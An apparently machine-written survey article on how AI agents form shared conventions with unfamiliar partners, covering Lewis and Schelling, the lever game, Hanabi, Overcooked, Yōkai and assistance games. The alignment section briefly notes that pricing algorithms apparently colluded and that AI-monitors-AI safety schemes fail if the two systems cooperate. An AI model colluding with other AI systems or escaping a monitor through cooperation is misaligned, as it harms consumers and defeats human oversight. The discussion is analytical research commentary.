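# Forming shared conventions with unfamiliar human partners as a test of cooperative alignment

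## Conventions and the problem of the unfamiliar partner

A convention is a regular way of acting or speaking that partners rely on to coordinate, although another way would have worked as well. Drivers keep to the right in some countries and to the left in others, and English speakers say "dog" where French speakers say "chien". An artificial agent that works with people also depends on conventions, because its partner has to understand what it does. The agent can aim at exactly the outcome its human partner wants and still fail that partner if its signals mean something only to itself or its copies. This problem is distinct from the more familiar worry that an AI system might pursue the wrong goal.

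Researchers study the problem of the unfamiliar partner in cooperative games, where all players receive the same reward. No player can gain at a partner's expense, so a low score must come from poor play or from partners misreading each other. The terms for describing these misreadings come partly from 1960s philosophy and economics and partly from computer science since 2010.

### Conventions and focal points

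David Lewis gave the standard philosophical account of convention in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which several people each choose an action, the result depends on everyone's choices, and more than one combination would suit everybody. One of his examples comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. To resume, one party had to ring back while the other waited, and if both rang or both waited, they weren't reconnected. Residents got into the habit of letting the original caller ring back, and the habit lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped. A rule that the older party rings back would have worked almost as well.

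Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. R is a convention when the following hold:

- everyone conforms to R, and everyone expects the others to conform;
- people rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
- everyone wants universal conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform;
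- everyone would have felt the same about some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The clause about R′ captures the arbitrariness of conventions. Everybody breathes, but breathing is not a convention because it has no alternative.

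Philosophers have since attacked nearly every part of this account. Two of the objections reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bear on machines. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge argues that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because they could have learned a different one with comparable effort and used it for the same purposes. If Burge is right, and his example is persuasive, an experimenter only needs to find out whether partners rely on a signal and whether a different signal could have served the same purpose, not whether a neural network "knows that its partner knows" anything.

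People who share no convention can sometimes still coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that most situations offer a focal point, a clue on which expectations can converge, and that each person picks it because each expects the other to expect it. In his best-known example, two people must meet in New York City but have had no chance to arrange where. In Aaron Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling recalled that in the 1950s a large share of the people he asked, many of them Yale students, chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. Students in New England went on dates in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. Later students he asked almost never gave that answer.

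So a focal point depends on the population as much as on the problem. Schelling wrote that prominence depends "on time and place and who the people are". It also depends on uniqueness. In one of his experiments, people had to pick a meeting point on a map that showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one and met nobody. An agent that has learned only the rules of a game may well find what is unique in it, but it won't learn from the rules what a particular group of people finds prominent.

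### Community conventions and pair conventions

Lewis's definition sets no minimum size for the population. The telephone habit held across a town, but Lewis also describes a convention among "just two people" who meet every week. At first they make a new appointment each time, and after a while they simply turn up at the usual place. In another of his examples, borrowed from David Hume, two rowers fall into a common rhythm. Their convention lasts a few minutes, and neither could easily describe it.

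The difference in size matters a great deal when strangers meet, because a newcomer can learn a community convention, one known across a group, in advance. New residents of Oberlin learned the telephone rule from their neighbours or from experience. The ordinary meanings of words are community conventions, and so are the H-Group conventions, a published system of signals for the card game Hanabi that players on the website hanab.live learn and use. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of pickup soccer, where people who have never trained together agree before the start who will play in goal.

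A pair convention is one that two partners build by interacting with each other. It does not exist before they first meet, so neither can learn it in advance. Psychologists call a pair convention about what to name something a "conceptual pact".

Pair conventions grow mostly out of precedent, but Lewis saw that a precedent can be followed in more than one way. Suppose that I telephoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you telephone me and the line goes dead again. Following yesterday's precedent could mean that I should call back, because I did so yesterday, or that you should, because yesterday the original caller did. Lewis says the precedent also supports countless other readings that nobody would think of. Further cases help by ruling out some readings, but on his account people usually manage to coordinate because they happen to notice the same analogies and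 ignore the same ones.

A machine may not share this tendency. An agent could record everything its partner did, try to follow precedent, and still extend it in a way no person would find natural. It could also have one kind of convention without the other. For instance, it could know the whole H-Group system but never notice that its partner uses one hint in their own way.

### Self-play and the lever game

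Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. During training a single learning algorithm controls all the players and adjusts them, game after game, toward a higher reward. Programs for chess, Go and poker reached superhuman strength this way. In those games one side's gain is the other's loss, and there, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, it does no harm that the copies have adapted to each other, because all optimal policies are interchangeable. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed.)

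In cooperative games, the adaptation is harmful. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Each self-play run settles on one side at random. A robot never collides with its own copy, but robots from separate runs collide half the time.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game simple enough to work out on paper. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. The players share no labels for the levers, so neither can infer that the other will choose "number one" or "the one on the left".

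Consider what self-play does here. Early in a training run both copies pull levers more or less at random. By chance one of the nine better levers gets a slight lead, the reward for matching strengthens that choice in both copies, and by the end both always pull it. Their score is 1, the highest the game allows. Now train another agent in the same way from a different random start. It too scores 1 with its copy, but its lever is equally likely to be any of the nine. Put the two agents together and the chance that they have learned the same lever is one in nine:

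- with its own copy: 1 × 1 = 1
- with an independently trained agent: (1/9 × 1) + (8/9 × 0) ≈ 0.11

The average combines pairs of agents that match every time with pairs that never do, and since their policies are fixed, playing more rounds changes nothing. Two players choosing among the ten levers at random would average 0.099, so with a stranger the perfectly trained agent scores about a hundredth of a point more than an untrained one. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random starts, self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate when paired with one another. More training would not have helped, because they already had the maximum score in self-play, which was all that training measured.

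The second kind of measurement is generally called cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average total reward when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Self-play training searches for the pair of policies that maximizes J. If one run yields the pair (A₁, A₂) and another yields (B₁, B₂), the self-play scores are J(A₁, A₂) and J(B₁, B₂), and the cross-play score is the average of J(A₁, B₂) and J(B₁, A₂).

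Chirra and colleagues use the term inter-seed cross-play when the runs use the same method and differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events. They call a high score on it necessary but not sufficient for coordination with unseen partners, which seems right. Agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work well with anyone else, but agents trained by the same method may agree for reasons that an outsider does not share.

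### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research programmes study partners who have never met. One is zero-shot coordination, which in the broad sense means cooperating with an independently trained partner at a first meeting. Hu and colleagues define it more strictly. In their setting, several designers build agents separately. The designers can agree on a learning rule but cannot compare the strategies their agents learn, and the agents then play together once. Hu and colleagues have in mind cases such as autonomous cars from different firms meeting in traffic.

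In the test as Treutlein and colleagues specify it, each player runs the agreed algorithm, keeps one of the resulting agents and discards the rest, and the kept agents play one episode together. The shared algorithm represents the common way of thinking that people bring to a new problem, and the separate runs represent people's independent decisions. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that designers who may share a whole algorithm could include an arbitrary tie-breaking rule in it, which is the kind of private understanding the test is meant to exclude. They therefore propose that designers share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds. This proposal is informal, and what counts as a high-level idea is open to dispute.

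Ad hoc teamwork, in which somebody else programmed an agent's teammates, is the older and wider problem. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, says that an agent must be ready to cooperate with many types of teammates without prior coordination. Stone's slides for the work (2010) contrast this with the usual situation, in which people practise together and designers give their robots a common language or a "locker room agreement".

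Strict zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork differ mainly in what they assume about the partner. Strict zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner's designer faced the same problem and used the same general method to solve it. An ad hoc teammate can be anything, including a person or an agent with peculiar habits learned in self-play. Hu and colleagues note that, in practice, work on ad hoc teams also usually lets the agent learn about its teammates during the interaction, whereas a pure zero-shot agent arrives with a fixed policy and has no time to update it. A fixed policy can still respond to the history of the current game, and Treutlein and colleagues observe that in many settings the best zero-shot policies introduce conventions within an episode.

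Treutlein and colleagues use the levers to show how much the two problems can differ. If an agent is paired with self-play agents, none of them ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so the best it can do is pick one of the other nine and collect 0.11 on average. If the partner's designer was also preparing for a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the sensible choice for both agents, since it is the only one that either can single out, and both receive 0.9. Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, leads agents to this choice. The focal point is then the lever that pays least, which Lewis had allowed for when he wrote that a salient option need only be unique in some conspicuous way, and might even be "uniquely bad".

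Because people have not been trained with anyone's learning algorithm, an agent that meets a person is, strictly speaking, doing ad hoc teamwork rather than zero-shot coordination. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) classifies tests with people, or with programs trained to play like them, the same way. Research on zero-shot coordination applies to such meetings only to the extent that people also look for solutions a stranger could find. That is plausible in the lever game, but less so for a group that has spent years refining its own conventions.

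### Three games

**Hanabi** is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) sets out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared information tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the third mistake ends the game. Under strict scoring the team then gets zero, but some researchers let it keep the points on the table, so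 scores from different papers are not always comparable.

With so few tokens, players have to convey more with a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose the red stack stands at 1, and your partner points to a single card in your hand and says "red". Literally, this means that the card is red and your others are not. If you can see no other red cards, it could be any of the nine that remain, and only two of those are the 2 that the stack needs. Based on the literal content alone, playing the card would fail seven times in nine. But your partner chose to use a scarce token on that card now, so many players would take the hint to mean "play this" and do so. In 9,017 plays by human pairs on hanab.live, Fukushima and colleagues found that plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than would be expected from the literal content of the hints.

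Agents that learn Hanabi by self-play also give hints meanings beyond their literal content, but they invent those meanings themselves. Hu and colleagues trained a dozen agents with one strong self-play method, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, both agents had the same goal and every hint was true, but the first agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and the second took that hint to mean "play your second card".

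Another self-play agent in the same study shows why inter-seed cross-play is not sufficient. It scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, and averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Some of that drop surely reflects the players' skill, but an experimenter who had tested the agent only with those other seeds would have had no warning of it.

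In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues turned **Overcooked**, a video game about a shared kitchen, into a simplified test for pairs of agents. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles and counters. They put three onions in a pot for each soup, wait for it to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and take it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns points for both cooks, who aim to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. The cooks cannot talk, so they have to watch each other move to settle who fetches onions, who handles dishes and who gives way in a narrow passage. Chirra and colleagues note that some kitchens in a later version, Overcooked V2, require the partners to establish a convention during play.

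In a **reference game**, two players see the same set of pictures, often abstract shapes with no obvious names. One player, the director, knows which picture is the target and describes it in words. The pair succeeds if the other player, the matcher, picks it out. In the repeated form of the game, the same pictures return each round in a new order. A director might begin with "the one that looks like a dancer with one leg up, leaning left" and after a few rounds say only "the dancer". By then the short name is a pair convention. The matcher understands it at once, while someone who joined in the last round might see three shapes that could be dancers.

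## What the test can and cannot show about alignment

Before choosing a game, an experimenter has to decide what claim the result should support. A high score with strangers supports the modest claim that an agent can understand new partners and make itself understood. The stronger claims that the agent can work out what people want, or that it is aligned, need other evidence. A low score can also be interpreted in more than one way.

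### The argument from shared payoffs

Because the players share one reward, cooperative games seem to isolate misunderstanding. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call this situation pure common interest. Suppose that two players meet in such a game and that all of the following are true:

- both try to get as much of the shared reward as they can;
- each scores well with a familiar partner;
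- together they score badly.

The low score must come from ways of playing that do not fit together, since neither conflicting goals nor plain incompetence can explain it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this miscoordination in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* and give an example from simulated driving. They fine-tuned one copy of the older language model GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two copies shared the goal of letting the vehicle through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

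The argument is valid, but two of its premises need checking each time. An experimenter can check competence by recording how the agent scores with copies of itself and how pairs of people score with each other. Establishing that both players have the same goal is harder. As Hammond and colleagues point out, two people rarely share exactly the same objectives. Teammates, for example, want to win the match, but each may also care about who scores.

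*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from *Overcooked* in which a person wants to cook tomato soup, although onion soup would earn more points. An agent trained only for points ignores the person's moves towards the tomatoes, and the pair ends up with worthless soups of mixed onions and tomatoes. Anyone who saw only the score would record a failure to coordinate, without knowing that the person had a goal the reward left out. Paying participants according to the score should bring their goals closer to the reward, and asking them afterwards what they were trying to do would show how much difference remains.

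The premise can also fail on the machine's side. Only the score shapes a Hanabi agent trained from scratch, but a language model comes to the game with habits from other training and learns the goal from an instruction, so it may not pursue the score wholeheartedly.

### Ability and disposition

An agent may fail its partner because it lacks the ability to work out what the partner means, or because it understands but lacks the disposition to act accordingly. For instance, language models that shorten their descriptions only when told to are able to shorten them but not disposed to do so unprompted.

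A comprehension check helps to separate failures of ability from failures with other causes. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) applies such a check to 121 failures by 11 language models in scenarios where new information had changed the situation. Llama-3.1-8B took the new information into account in only 59% of its failures, which suggests limited ability. Most of the models rejected a whole type of action, and a separate test of whether they could predict the consequences suggested that poor understanding was not the explanation. In Hanabi, an experimenter could pause after a hint and ask the model what its partner meant. A wrong answer would point to limited ability, while a right answer followed by a move that ignores it would point to another cause.

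The timing of the question probably matters. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which put language models in simulated crimes, found that their statements afterwards did not reliably reflect how they had behaved. It also found that two models performed about equally well but had "over-harm" rates of 18.3% and 5.0%, so measuring the models' ability did not reveal how they tended to behave.

Whether either kind of failure counts as misalignment depends on the definition. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), people commonly describe alignment as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Read literally, that definition covers both kinds, because a robot that misreads a hint and ruins the game has not acted as its partner intended. Dafoe and colleagues define alignment more narrowly, as the machine's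 preferences being what the human intends. A person and a machine aligned in this sense have purely common interests, but they can still misread each other.

The narrower sense of alignment is more useful for interpreting a test, because poor aims and ignorance of conventions need different remedies. Teaching a machine the H-Group conventions will not improve its aims, or vice versa. Still, a person who relies on the machine needs it to have good aims and to know the conventions, and a misunderstanding does just as much damage whether or not we call it misalignment.

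### Learning the goal from the person

In Hanabi, both players know the goal from the start. Outside games, a machine usually has to find out what the person wants, and a convention test with a known goal does not measure whether it can. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model of this task that researchers now often call an assistance game.

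An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and observe what the other did. Because both want to maximize the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ from the human's actions, and the human has a reason to make those actions informative.

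One of their examples shows how these incentives work. The human and robot make office supplies, and θ says how much the human values a paperclip relative to a staple:

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples, and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it assumes that the human simply makes whatever is worth most at the time, two things can happen:

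- The human makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. To this human they are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.
- The human makes one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that the human values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

Giving up 0.02 at the start gains the human about four points overall. Acting as an expert who ignores the onlooker is therefore not always the best way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to act differently when they know a robot is learning from them.

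Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built a robot that expects people to choose actions partly to inform it. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, which must contain no spinach, but the robot initially believes the person wants salad, which needs spinach. On the second turn the person waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so the robot infers soup. A robot that reads actions literally sees the same wait but fails to infer soup, because it assumes the person behaves as if the robot already knew the recipe.

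In simulations with four possible recipes, a robot that expected to be taught cooked the right meal 97% of the time with a person who was teaching it. The rate was 46% when the person ignored what the robot might infer and the robot read actions literally. The simulated people followed the same model of human behaviour that the robot assumed, so the 97% is more like a self-play score than a result with strangers.

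Fisac and colleagues illustrate the remaining difficulty with a person who has a red button and a blue button and wants a robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue for the red one would work just as well if both the person and the robot expected it. The shared reward doesn't determine which convention to use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies by assuming that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, and they leave the case without perfect coordination to future work. An assistance game therefore does not replace a test of conventions, because a machine has to share some way of reading a person's actions before it can learn the person's goal from them.

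Assistance games have since been applied to much larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. This is direct evidence that a machine helped with a goal it had to infer, which Hanabi scores cannot provide.

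### Which mistake about the person costs more

A robot that meets a stranger does not know whether the stranger is teaching or just doing the task (being "literal"). Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does more harm. In their opening example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teaching person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

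Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it should lower the chance to one in three, since pavement is half as likely when grass is allowed as when it is forbidden. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it should lower the chance to zero. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person draws a conclusion that is too weak but in the right direction, whereas one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher can become certain of something false, because that person may have chosen the pavement for no reason.

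Milli and Dragan prove a general version for every game with a common payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs rank as follows:

1. a teaching person and a robot that expects teaching;
2. a teaching person and a robot that reads literally;
3. a literal person and a robot that reads literally;
4. a literal person and a robot that expects teaching.

The proof takes three steps. The first pair does at least as well as the second because expecting teaching is, by definition, the robot's best response to a teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because teaching is defined as improving on literal behaviour with a robot that reads literally. The third does at least as well as the fourth because reading literally is the best response to a literal person.

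Real people fitted the theory only partly. Milli and Dragan used records of 60 people who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or lose them points. Some were told only to earn points, and others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, it did worse when it assumed that literal people were teaching than when it took teachers literally. But taking people literally was also slightly more accurate with those who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better therefore did not improve its inferences, partly because people varied. The teaching model described only 70% of the supposed teachers better than the literal model did.

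When a machine may guess wrong about a stranger, this result favours reading too little into the stranger's actions over reading too much. It does not mean that machines should take everything literally. The best pair in the ranking is still the one in which both sides look beyond the literal, and a Hanabi player who took hints literally would miss most of their meaning. The result also gives experimenters a reason to record what they told participants about the machine, because people who think they are teaching may act differently from people who think they are only playing.

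### Scores that hide a poor partner

A person who works around a machine's faults can make it look like a better partner than it is. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, looked for this in the cooking game Overcooked with 36 participants, five of them in a pilot, and four kinds of agent designed to work with strangers. They counted how often one player's action made the other's possible and contributed to a finished soup, as when one cook leaves an onion on the counter and the other puts it in the pot.

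In a kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of people's attempts to work together, depending on the agent. The score was only weakly correlated with how much the cooks cooperated (0.19). Where the layout forced the cooks to depend on each other, the share of attempts the agents failed to take up was roughly 40%, and the correlation rose to 0.81.

A second comparison suggests that people were compensating for the agents' shortcomings. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a simple program that kept passing onions across the counter whatever its partner did. Two of the agents scored zero with the program but averaged about 41 and 23 points with people. Unlike the program, people could abandon a plan that wasn't working and cook by themselves. Ignoring an onion is not always a mistake,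 since an agent may be quicker alone, but that is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) similarly reports that teams of one person and one agent kept a steady score from episode to episode while the share of dishes delivered by each partner changed. The agent could do most of the work alone, so its skill probably masked the person's learning.

Human partners adapt to each other all the time, and some researchers make mutual adaptation an aim of training, so it is not a fault when people adapt to a machine. It becomes a problem when the machine gets credit in the score for the person's effort. Experimenters can guard against this by choosing tasks that neither player can finish alone, counting how often each player responds to the other, and adding a partner that does not adapt.

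### Good partners with bad aims

Even an agent that does its full share may be a good partner only because its designers gave it the right goal for the game. Confidence tricksters are also good at reading strangers, so that skill does not show that an agent has good aims. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They define cooperative AI research as taking agents' preferences as given, and leave it to alignment research to make those preferences what people intend. Observing an agent for longer may not show whether its preferences are the intended ones. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that behaviour under evaluation does not establish the disposition behind it, and that a vicious disposition can be at least as stable as a virtuous one.

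A convention test is still worth running because good aims alone are not enough, as the two drivers from different countries show. A pass rules out one way a machine with good aims could fail a person, but it should not count as evidence that the machine's aims are good.

The more serious objection is that the skill itself can do harm. An agent that picks the odd lever in the lever game can coordinate with another company's agent without communicating. This ability is useful for self-driving cars in traffic, but it could also help pricing agents collude. Hammond and colleagues describe how German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. Some safety methods also use one AI system to monitor another, and they fail if the two cooperate.

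Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both improve keep roughly the same chances against each other. They also argue that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have outdone smaller parasitic ones.

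The hypothesis is plausible, but much depends on the condition "widely shared". If machines become far better at coordinating with one another than with people, people would be left out and would have little reason to be reassured by the argument. Experimenters can at least check for this by reporting an agent's scores with people and with unfamiliar machines separately, because an average of the two could rise while the score with people stayed the same.

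## Choosing the game and the human partners

A test of conventions needs a game that partners can play well in more than one way, and a partner who did not develop their way of playing by training with the agent. Both choices affect how to interpret a score. An agent that does well at Hanabi with experienced online players may still do badly at agreeing with a stranger on a name for an odd shape.

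### What each game isolates

Hanabi suits the study of taught signals because an experimenter can give an agent the same written H-Group instructions that a new human player would read. The game is less useful now for testing how well agents play with others trained the same way. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between self-play and inter-seed cross-play in two-player Hanabi fell from 8.6% with Other-Play in 2020 to below 0.1% with the best recent method. But in tests by Chirra and colleagues, agents of the recent kind averaged 24.43 points with one another and 11.64 with programs trained on human games.

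Overcooked isolates the division of labour. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information to communicate, and an agent can often work out its role by watching its partner for a few seconds.

A reference game isolates naming. People need almost no instruction because they already know how to describe things. One transcript can show both community conventions, in the first descriptions, and pair conventions, in the later short names. But an agent must be able to use a human language to take part, which rules out most agents trained from scratch.

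### Why the original Overcooked is a weak test

An agent can score badly with a stranger because its training went wrong, because the stranger leads it into situations it has never seen, or because the two follow incompatible conventions. A test of conventions should measure only the last of these. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original Overcooked kitchens mostly measure how agents cope with unfamiliar situations.

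Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of several numbered bulbs. The bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. He can always tell the pet from the number, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped the partners, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner.

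To see how much of Overcooked's difficulty is of this kind, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten from a wider range of starting positions. They collected these positions by pairing the agents with one another, recording the games and saving every tenth moment. Each agent then trained with a copy of itself, starting from moments drawn at random from the collection, and the experimenters repeated the procedure ten times. Different agents never learned together, so they could not develop a common convention.

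| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens never had a gap, and in Forced Coordination the varied starts removed nearly all of it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, which is a little stronger than their results for the other two kitchens support. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where they suspect that two strategies work equally well, and a gap of 44 remained in Counter Circuit. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real problem of convention, but an experimenter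 who sees only a low cross-play score in one of these kitchens can't tell how much.

How well an agent copes with unfamiliar situations still matters to its human partner. Gessler and colleagues played with agents that Carroll's group had released and found that putting plates on several counters was enough to make the agents stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion. A person would rightly call such an agent a bad partner, but the problem isn't a disagreement about conventions, and teaching the agent new ones would not fix it.

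### Kitchens where partners must settle on a signal

OvercookedV2, the replacement that Gessler and colleagues built, gives the cooks something to communicate. There are several ingredients and recipes, each cook sees only a small area, and a sign showing the current recipe may be visible to one of them alone. The cook who knows the recipe has to get it across to the other without words. The new kitchens come in three classes:

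- **Grounded coordination.** The informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, at a cost in points. Self-play agents learn to avoid the cost with a private code, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter, which a stranger cannot read.
- **Demo cook.** There is no button. The informed cook can put the right ingredient in the pot, and the other has to understand this as a demonstration.
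- **Test-time protocol formation.** There is no button and no obvious demonstration, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct.

The kitchens for protocol formation give each pair a reason to build its own convention, which the original game did not. For example, the informed cook might leave an onion on the middle counter. The other cook guesses which recipe this means, prepares it and delivers it. If the delivery succeeds, both have a precedent, and the next onion on that counter can mean the same recipe. If it fails, the other cook can rule out that interpretation. A fixed code learned in advance won't work with every stranger, because a stranger may start with a different signal.

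In the simpler of the two kitchens for protocol formation, agents trained from varied starting positions still coordinated poorly with one another. They scored 161 with their copies and −55 in cross-play with one another, compared with 145 and −81 for ordinary self-play agents. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. In the simpler demo kitchen, however, varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, so that kitchen still partly tests how agents cope with unfamiliar situations. Chirra and colleagues have since obtained much higher cross-play scores in all six kitchens using programs written by language models.

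### Yōkai

Hanabi's rules forbid false hints, which makes conventions easier to learn than they are in most of life. Yōkai, a cooperative card game that Ruhdorfer and colleagues turned into a test for artificial agents, has no such rule. The players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint card shows one or more colours and goes on top of a card in the layout. Nobody may then move or look at the covered card. A hint with two colours is ambiguous, and a player may even put it on a card of neither colour.

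At the start of a turn, a player may also declare the game over. If the cards are correctly grouped, the score is

5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (hints face up but not placed) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints)

In the small two-player version, with nine cards and four hints, a pair that uses every hint correctly gets 4 points. A pair that needs only one hint gets 5 × 3 + 1 = 16. If the cards are not grouped correctly, the players get nothing or lose points. So the best players stop as soon as they have good reason to think the grouping is correct, which usually means trusting what a partner's moves implied about cards they never saw themselves.

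This decision to stop gives experimenters a measure that Hanabi lacks. When self-play agents ended a game early with copies of themselves, they were right 92% of the time. With agents from other training runs, they were right 50% of the time, and their average score fell from 7.5 to 1.6. The agents still relied on their partners' moves but misread them.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that the ranking of training methods changed with the game. In Hanabi, the best method encourages agents to keep their choices varied during training. Off-Belief Learning, which stops agents from reading private meanings into past moves, comes second, and Other-Play third. In two-player Yōkai with nine cards, Other-Play came first and Off-Belief Learning last. Showing that a method produces good partners in general therefore requires testing it on more than one game.

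The test has limits. For the main comparisons, the experimenters showed the agents the colour of every card they had already looked at, because the agents failed at the ordinary game, where players have to remember the cards, even in self-play. They also failed in self-play at the versions with four players or sixteen cards. A game that agents cannot play with their own copies cannot be used to test conventions. The human average of 5.7 points comes from 25 games played by five people without this memory aid, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer it only as a rough illustration.

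### When the model has read about the game

An agent trained from scratch learns only from its training games, but a language model's training data may include the rules, strategy guides, research papers and even program code for the same kitchen used in the experiment. If so, a good score might come from a memorized solution.

Chirra and colleagues checked for this by questioning four models about OvercookedV2 and Hanabi. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six new kitchens or describe what made them difficult, although its programs had beaten every earlier method in them. Two Claude models named all six. None of the four could reproduce a kitchen's layout exactly. On Hanabi, the models scored 83% to 89% on recalling the simplest level of the H-Group conventions, but only 42% to 75% on applying them to worked examples, such as interpreting a partner's hint.

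These answers make simple memorisation unlikely, but a text can influence a model that fails to recall it. Chirra and colleagues found better evidence in two kitchens they designed themselves, where programs from different runs and different models still worked well together. They also worded the instructions differently for each run, so that the programs could not agree just because the models had read the same prompt.

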